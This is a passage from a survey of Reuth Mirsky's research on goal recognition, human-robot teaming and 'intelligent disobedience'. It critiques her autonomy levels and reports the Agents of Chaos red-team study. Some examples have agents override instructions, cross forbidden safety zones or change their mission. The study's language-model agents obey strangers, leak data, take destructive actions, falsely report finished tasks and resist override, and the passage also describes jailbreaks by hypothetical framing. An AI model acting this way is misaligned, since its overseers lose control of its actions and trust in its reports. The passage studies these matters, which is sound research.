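| Grid mazes | BG-GRAML / GRAQL | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Continuous mazes | BG-GRAML / DRACO | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Parking | GC-GRAML / GC-DRACO | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Robot arm | GC-GRAML / GC-DRACO | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

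GRAML was usually a little less accurate in the mazes, where the competing methods had trained on the same goals used in the test. It did clearly better at parking, but there the competitor was GC-DRACO, a variant that trains one agent for all goals.

The real gain is in adaptation time. With five parking goals, DRACO needed ten hours, while GC-GRAML averaged 36 seconds in that environment. Shamir and Mirsky report an adaptation time of zero for BG-GRAML, but this excludes the expert's work in providing examples. A planning program took about 18 minutes to produce them for five goals. They also report that GC-DRACO exceeded a two-hour limit while adapting. This is hard to reconcile with GC-DRACO's design, which trains the agent beforehand, and with the later software paper, which lists GC-DRACO as able to adapt to new goals.

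GRAML may fail to recognise goals in parts of the environment that its training didn't cover, and its accuracy fell as the number of possible goals rose. The tests used only simulated agents, so the results don't show how well one example would work for a person, who may reach the same goal in a very different way.

### People who block a robot on purpose

The Austin hallway experiment was about avoiding conflicts, but people sometimes step in front of a robot because they want it to stop. In *Recognition and Identification of Intentional Blocking in Social Navigation*, Mirsky and Shpiro (2024) give the example of a hospital worker who blocks a delivery robot to type in a new request. The robot should stay where it is or come closer rather than steer around her, so it has to infer why she is in its way.

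Einav Shpiro, whose master's thesis was on this subject, and Mirsky proposed a vocabulary that separates intentional obstruction from accidental blocking. They also designed NIMBLE (Navigational Intentions Model for BLocking Estimation), a sequence of processing steps that developers can implement differently on different robots. They evaluated it for a hospital robot, with a statistical analysis of generated data and an exploratory test using input from the robot's sensors. NIMBLE distinguished the types of intention accurately in both. But generated data contains only the kinds of behaviour the researchers thought to include, so this is weaker evidence than a trial in a working hospital would be.

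The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, funded this research with two grants, and Mirsky was the only principal investigator on both. According to Mirsky's CV, the first was for recognising intentional blocks (2022–2023, 790,000 shekels or $247,000) and the second was for handling them (2023–2025, 700,000 shekels or $176,000).

Local customs also affect what counts as being in the way. *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) contrasts the United States, where strangers avoid touching, with Israel, where a light touch in a crowd is not unusual. A robot designed for American crowds might struggle to get through a crowd in Israel, and Americans might find a robot designed for Israeli crowds too aggressive.

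Mirsky, Xuesu Xiao of George Mason University and Ross Mead of the company Semio applied for a joint US–Israel grant to develop robots that adapt to such differences. The US National Science Foundation approved funding for 2024–2027, but Mirsky could not take up the Israeli half, from the US–Israel Binational Science Foundation, because she had moved abroad.

### What a question costs the person who answers it

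In Mirsky's earlier models of when to question a teammate, the cost of a question was a number known in advance. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that cost in people. Their experiment in Austin turned the worker-and-fetcher game into a physical task on an 8-by-8-metre floor.

Each participant walked to a station labelled with three shapes while remembering ten words, such as cities or fruits, to write down on arrival. The robot, controlled by a hidden operator, asked a question on the way and brought a pen of the right colour for that station whatever the participant answered. Thirty people aged 18 to 22 each did one trial without a question, then 15 with questions in random order, which gave 450 trials with questions. The researchers varied the distance (1.2 to 5 metres), the timing and the wording.

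The questions hardly affected memory. Participants recalled 75.3% of the words when the robot asked nothing, and between 74.9% and 75.8% on average under the various conditions with questions. Of 27 comparisons on the memory task, only one was significant: when the robot asked from 5 metres away, 95.7% of the words that people wrote down were correct, compared with 97.9% without a question. One such result in 27 is about what chance would produce. (There may also be an error in the published figures, because a third measure, accuracy, is 51.7% for the trial without questions, when the other two figures imply about 74%.)

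People did rate the robot as less helpful whenever it asked something. They found it significantly more distracting when it asked from 5 metres away or asked "What station are you going to?", but not when it asked whether they were going to a particular station. The differences were often less than one point on a five-point scale. Asking people where they are going is the most informative question, but it also seems to annoy them most. Mirsky and colleagues had left this question out of their 2020 experiments.

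Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is nearby, even if it might not need the answer, to avoid having to ask from further away later. The evidence for this is thin. The trial without a question always came first, when participants were fresh. Three of the five questionnaire statements were also about the question or the answer, such as whether it was easy to convey the information, so they made little sense when the robot had asked nothing.

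How much a question helps also depends on the answer. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) studies systems that a person and a program control together, such as a car that can block its driver's lane changes. The program has no access to how the person makes decisions, but it can consult an "oracle", either a teacher who knows the whole system or an expert who knows only the person's part. Inbal Avraham, a master's student, and Mirsky compared three rules for when to ask. One rule was to ask whenever the program gave its best action a probability of 95% or less. In a task that required a fixed sequence of actions, the program failed 98% of the time without help, 86% with this rule and an expert, and at most 1% with this rule and a teacher. In another task, always following the expert's advice raised the failure rate from 49% to 99%. In a simulated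 moon landing, the 95% rule with a teacher reduced failures from 34% to 24%, with about 20 questions in 200 steps. The paper won a best paper award at ICAD 2025, an IEEE conference on AI and data analytics.

### The Rebellion and Disobedience in AI workshops

In 2022 Mirsky and Stone started a series of workshops called Rebellion and Disobedience in AI (RaD-AI) with David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who had written about rebel agents with Coman. In their call for papers, the organizers challenged the assumption that a good agent is one that complies with its commands, and asked, "When and how should an artificial agent rebel or otherwise disobey?"

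The first workshop took place on 9 May 2022 at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents. The programme (AAMAS, 2022) shows that participants interpreted the question broadly. Thomas Arnold, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz presented the paper "Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey". Others discussed legal ideas of discretion, robots that fail on purpose, and whether a robot may pretend not to know something to help a pupil learn.

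The second workshop, on 30 May 2023, included a session called "Consistency check", also the name of the fourth step in Mirsky and Stone's model of intelligent disobedience. An early version of the interruption study won the best paper award there. The organisers held further workshops in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Mirsky also helped organise a related workshop at a human-robot interaction conference. In *Rebellion and Disobedience in Human-Robot Interaction (RaD-HRI)*, Briggs, Law and colleagues describe that workshop's subject as situations in which a robot may work better with people if it sometimes disobeys.

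## Tufts University, since 2024: the case for AI teammates that can refuse

Mirsky moved to Tufts University in Medford, Massachusetts, in the 2024–25 academic year. Tufts University's *Tufts welcomes new faculty in 2024* (2024) lists her among seven new full-time engineering faculty. In December 2026, the university's *Faculty* page still listed her as an assistant professor of computer science, with theory of mind and intelligent disobedience among her research areas. She still runs the GOLD lab, and she teaches a course on goal and plan recognition in the autumn and one on multi-agent systems in the spring.

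Others at Tufts had worked on robots that decline orders long before Mirsky arrived. Matthias Scheutz, who heads the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory in the same department, published a paper with Gordon Briggs in 2015 on how a robot could reject an instruction appropriately. According to Tufts University, Scheutz's lab concentrates on robots that people instruct in ordinary language, and wants them to justify their behaviour by referring to norms and ethical principles. Mirsky's lab focuses more on inferring what the person wants. Another colleague, Elaine Short, designs assistive robots using focus groups and user studies, which a guide robot would also need.

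In 2025 Mirsky gave a New Faculty Highlight talk at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the abstract, *Bad AI, Good AI* (Mirsky, 2025), she writes that a guide robot has to reason about people's goals, choose when to interrupt them and work in close physical contact with them. She had studied the first problem in her doctorate and the other two in Austin.

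### Why a teammate should be able to refuse

Mirsky (2025) extended the argument from guide robots to AI teammates in general in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, published in *AI Magazine*. Mirsky argues that most cooperative AI systems follow instructions without question, which limits what they can contribute to a team. For example, a person steering a robot remotely may not know about an obstacle the robot has detected, and if the robot obeys anyway, the team gains nothing from the detection.

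The argument depends on a *persistent mission*, Mirsky's term for the objectives an agent keeps from one instruction to the next, like the global objectives in the five-step model she developed with Stone. An agent that refuses a person's instruction for the sake of this mission is still working for that person.

Her description of existing systems is too broad, since chatbots often refuse requests. But a chatbot that won't help with a crime is usually enforcing its developer's rules against the user's wishes. Most of Mirsky's examples involve an instruction that would defeat the user's own purpose. Refusing those is harder, because the agent has to know what the purpose is.

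### Six levels of autonomy

Mirsky sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5, and imagines an act of disobedience at each:

| Level | Example of an agent | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | A factory arm repeats fixed motions without sensing anything | The arm stops because a motor is faulty, which only looks like disobedience |
| L1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections but changes nothing without approval | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
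| L2: occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles | It refuses to go on because there is a small animal in its path |
| L3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot stitches a wound but leaves complex decisions to the surgeon | It pauses stitching by a human operator when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| L4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot manages the stock inside a fenced site, where supervisors can redirect it | In an emergency, it drives through a safety zone that it is supposed to avoid |
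| L5: full autonomy | A digital agronomist makes all the decisions about planting, watering and harvesting | It switches the farm to a completely different crop, which its original mission did not include |

Some real systems already disobey at L2 and L3. Mirsky's example for L2 is a wheelchair controller by Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), which blends the user's commands with standing objectives such as safe navigation, so it may change a command. This controller does more than the wheelchair in the Grand Challenge, which only avoided walls.

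At L3, she cites underwater, land and air vehicles that can override a human operator. Navigation suits such disobedience because the goal is clear, the rules are well defined and the sensors give quick, reliable feedback. In surgery, teaching and mental health care, goals are more complex and feedback may come late or rarely, so designers prefer agents that comply. Her own L3 example, however, is a surgical robot. Unexpected bleeding is a good reason for a robot to alert the surgeon, but less clearly a reason to let it decide when to interrupt a stitch.

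The grammar checker is a weaker example. A lawyer may have dismissed the correction because the odd wording was deliberate, and the program probably has less information about the document than she does. A guide dog that refuses to cross has usually noticed something its handler hasn't. The dog also only stops, as the vacuum does, and the person can decide what to do next. The grammar checker makes the change itself, and the lawyer may not notice until after she has signed. Disobedience is easiest to defend when the agent has information the person lacks and the person can easily reverse what it has done.

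### Objections

One objection is that an AI system can't really disobey, because its developers programmed it to refuse. Mirsky replies that the disobedience is towards the user. If the vacuum won't move when its owner tells it to, it has disobeyed the owner, even if the manufacturer planned this.

That use of the word is reasonable but broad. A lift that won't move while its doors are open would also be disobeying its passengers. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) give a stricter definition in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, arguing that true disobedience requires some understanding of the instruction. Mirsky's guide robot would probably meet this requirement, since it has to work out what its handler wants before it overrides her. The vacuum probably wouldn't, since it only has to detect an animal.

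A more practical worry is that if an agent can override instructions, a user might persuade it to override its own safeguards too. People already get around the safety rules of language models by presenting a harmful request as a hypothetical question or part of a film script. Mirsky acknowledges the risk and proposes a second layer of protection for the disobedience mechanism, which she calls "Level-2 guardrails" (unrelated to L2 on her scale).

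She doesn't explain how this layer would work. If it relied on the same kind of judgement as the first, the same trick might defeat both. A fixed rule would be harder to trick but less able to deal with unforeseen situations, which is the main reason for wanting intelligent disobedience. A partial solution would be to let agents refuse or stop on their own judgement but not let them take forbidden actions. Someone could still trick the vacuum into stopping for no reason, which would be a nuisance, but could no longer trick the warehouse robot into entering a safety zone.

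Mirsky writes that a refusal that surprises people may make them trust the agent less, even when the result is good. She cites research by Vered and colleagues in which operators performed better when they could ask for information as needed than when they got a fixed sequence of explanations. This suggests that a guide robot should stop first and explain when the handler asks. Explaining on request would also help with what happens after a refusal, which the five-step model from Austin mostly left out.

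### Mirsky's limits, and whether L4 and L5 fit them

Mirsky proposes limiting early research to agents that have a persistent mission and fully share the objectives of their human teammates, as a guide robot does. Work in areas such as law enforcement, where people's objectives conflict, would come later. Researchers should also define clearly what the agent may do on its own, and test it in controlled settings where its designers can fully understand how it reaches decisions. Human designers should keep ultimate control. A surgical robot might act by itself in an emergency, but its developers would set the threshold for doing so, under whatever regulations apply.

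Starting with shared objectives makes the problem easier but removes some of the danger researchers need to study. Mirsky's main cautionary example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which endangers its crew because its orders to keep the mission secret conflict with its duty to obey the crew. An agent that fully shared its crew's objectives would not face this conflict, so experiments with such agents can't show how to prevent it.

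An agent can also share a person's objectives without knowing exactly what they are. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) that Mirsky considers promising, a robot and a person work towards the same reward, but the robot has to learn what that reward is by interacting with the person. Until it has learned this well enough, the robot may override a correct instruction, even though it is designed to serve the person.

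The examples for L4 and L5 don't fit the limits well. The warehouse robot enters a zone that its designers told it to avoid. If they had added an exception for emergencies, the robot would have permission to enter and wouldn't be breaking a constraint. Without the exception, it crosses a boundary that Mirsky wants designers to define and keep.

The agronomist goes further, because it changes the mission itself. If its mission were defined more broadly, as keeping the farm profitable, the new crop could serve that mission better, but the agent could also justify almost anything, including overruling a farmer who wanted to grow wheat.

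Mirsky presents the limits as a starting point, so L4 and L5 probably lie outside them for now. She writes that researchers might later drop the assumption of shared objectives, but gives no test for when that would be safe.

In 2025 she also wrote that disobedience at L4 and above was uncommon because it required long deliberation that was beyond current technology. She kept this claim in her November 2026 revision, but it is out of date. Language models now reason at length before they act, including about conflicting instructions. Agents can also break limits without deliberating about them.

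*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which Mirsky co-wrote with 37 others, provides some evidence of this. The team gave AI agents based on language models their own email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. Some reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Others accepted human authority in principle but resisted or mishandled attempts to override them.

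Shapira and colleagues place these agents at L2 on Mirsky's scale. The agents could carry out tasks such as sending email, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and they should hand control back to their owner, as L3 requires. So agents can resist human control well below L4. This resistance differs from what Mirsky recommends, because her ideal agent must first work out the person's real aim, and it departs from an instruction only to serve that aim.

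Many of the failures support her complaint about obedience, since the agents were too willing to do what strangers asked. But they also point to a problem that a guide robot with one handler largely avoids. An agent has to know whose instructions count before it can judge which ones to refuse. The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how common they are. Its setup also went against the software makers' advice to keep untrusted people away from the agents' communication channels.

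### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

In 2026 Benedikt Hornig and Mirsky modelled the choice between obeying and refusing mathematically as the Intelligent Disobedience Game, a type of *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is a person who gives an instruction without seeing which actions would cause harm. The follower is an assistant that can see this and can obey or override the instruction. An instruction may lead to the goal, cause harm or do neither. If it does neither, Hornig and Mirsky's text and notation are inconsistent about whether the follower obeys, but obeying has the higher payoff.

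A one-step example with invented numbers shows how the players should reason. A handler wants to cross a road and can either tell her guide robot to go forward or stay where she is without giving an instruction. She and the robot get the same payoff: 10 if they cross safely, −100 if a car hits them, −1 if the robot refuses and 0 if she stays.

The robot's choice is simple. If a car is coming, refusing costs 1 and obeying costs 100, so it refuses. If the road is clear, it obeys. The handler can predict this, so she can work out what to expect before she gives the instruction. Suppose the chance of a car is 10%. With a robot that always obeys, her expected payoff is

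0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

and she should stay where she is. With a robot that refuses whenever a car is coming, it is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9

and she should tell it to cross. The robot's ability to refuse has made it worthwhile for her to give the instruction.

The table adds a busier road and a robot that fails to notice one car in five. Hornig and Mirsky's game assumes that the follower always recognises harm, so it does not include this robot.

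| Chance of a car | Robot always obeys | Robot notices every car | Robot misses one car in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 8.9 | 6.92 |
| 90% | −89 | 0.1 | −17.72 |

If the robot detects every car, the handler should tell it to cross even when there is a 90% chance of a car, because she loses so little when it refuses. If she does the same with the imperfect robot, she can expect a large loss. A refusal mechanism may therefore encourage people to take more risks, and it has to be reliable enough to offset the added risk.

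When the game has several steps, the players can fall into what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, in which the assistant keeps preventing harm but the person never reaches the goal. Suppose there is a deep trench between the handler and the shop. She says "hop up", the robot refuses, and she says it again. With the payoffs above, ten refusals subtract 10 points, but obeying the next instruction would still subtract 100, so the robot should refuse an eleventh time. To get out of the trap, the handler needs to give a different instruction, or the robot needs to suggest another route, which was the purpose of the mediation step in the Grand Challenge.

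Hornig and Mirsky also translate the game into a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which each action changes the situation and may bring a reward. Other researchers could use this version to train agents by reinforcement learning. The work is theoretical so far and has not been tested in experiments. It assumes that the world stays the same unless the players act, so it fits the trench better than the car, which would eventually drive past.

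### Theory of mind

The follower in the game knows what would cause harm, but a real robot would also have to consider what its handler knows. She may have already heard the car and mean "go when it has passed", in which case a robot that treats her instruction as a mistake has misunderstood her. The ability to work out what others know, believe and want is called *theory of mind*.

Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that she'll look in the basket. In 2025 Mirsky, Nitay Alon and two colleagues published *All You Need Is Sally-Anne*. Its tongue-in-cheek subtitle presents passing tests for three-year-olds as strong evidence that AI has theory of mind.

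Mirsky also helps to organise workshops on theory of mind for AI, and the proceedings of the first came out in 2025. With Matthew Taylor and William Yeoh, she has proposed adding theory of mind to *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several agents learn in the same environment. This would use her work on goal recognition in training the agents.

In another 2025 paper, Yotam Amitai, Mirsky and Ofra Amir studied what happens when an agent shares its beliefs about its teammate's goals. People felt that they were collaborating better, but the team's performance did not improve. A guide robot that tells its handler where it thinks she is going might likewise feel like a better partner without guiding her any better, so researchers would need to measure both.
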